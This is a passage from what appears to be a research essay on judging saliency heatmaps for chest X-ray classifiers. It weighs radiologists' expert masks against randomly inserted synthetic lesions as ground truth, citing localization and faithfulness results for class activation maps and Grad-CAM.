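Qiu's study gives the strongest evidence against relying on expert masks alone. Qiu built a map without the classifier by comparing each patch of an X-ray with the same patch in 1,000 other X-rays and marking what was unusual. By a lenient standard of overlap, this map located an average of 50% of findings across eight types, compared with 48% for class activation maps and 53% for Grad-CAM. A map can therefore match radiologists' annotations about as well as a standard explanation does while containing no information about the model.

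Multiplying this map by the class activation map raised the figure to 60%, a better match with the experts, but made the explanation worse. When Qiu covered patches of the X-ray and measured how the classifier's output changed, the combined map matched those changes worst of the three methods tested. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) gives a similar warning in its title about training meant to improve heatmaps.

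Inserting lesions does not solve this problem by itself, because a map of unusual tissue would probably mark most of them too, without any classifier. But unlike researchers who use scans of real patients, the experimenter can place the lesions at random, which makes the average mask useless for locating them, and can add equally visible lesions that carry no information about the label.

The main argument for expert masks is that inserted lesions are too simple to predict performance in a hospital. This is a fair objection to using the scores as they stand, because they differed so much between real and synthetic tumors. Scores based on expert masks from another hospital are also unreliable predictors. Grad-CAM's hit rate with the convolutional network was 54% at Stanford but 33% in the Vietnamese data.

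If a doctor wants a heatmap only to find the disease, the expert mask is the right reference, even if the classifier relied on something else. For that purpose, though, networks trained to outline disease did clearly better than heatmaps on both pneumothorax and pneumonia. If the heatmap is supposed to explain the classifier, the evaluator first needs evidence that the classifier used the marked region. An inserted lesion can provide that evidence. A real lesion with an expert mask can too, if it passes removal checks like those of Xiong and colleagues, but few of their cases passed, and those may not be typical.
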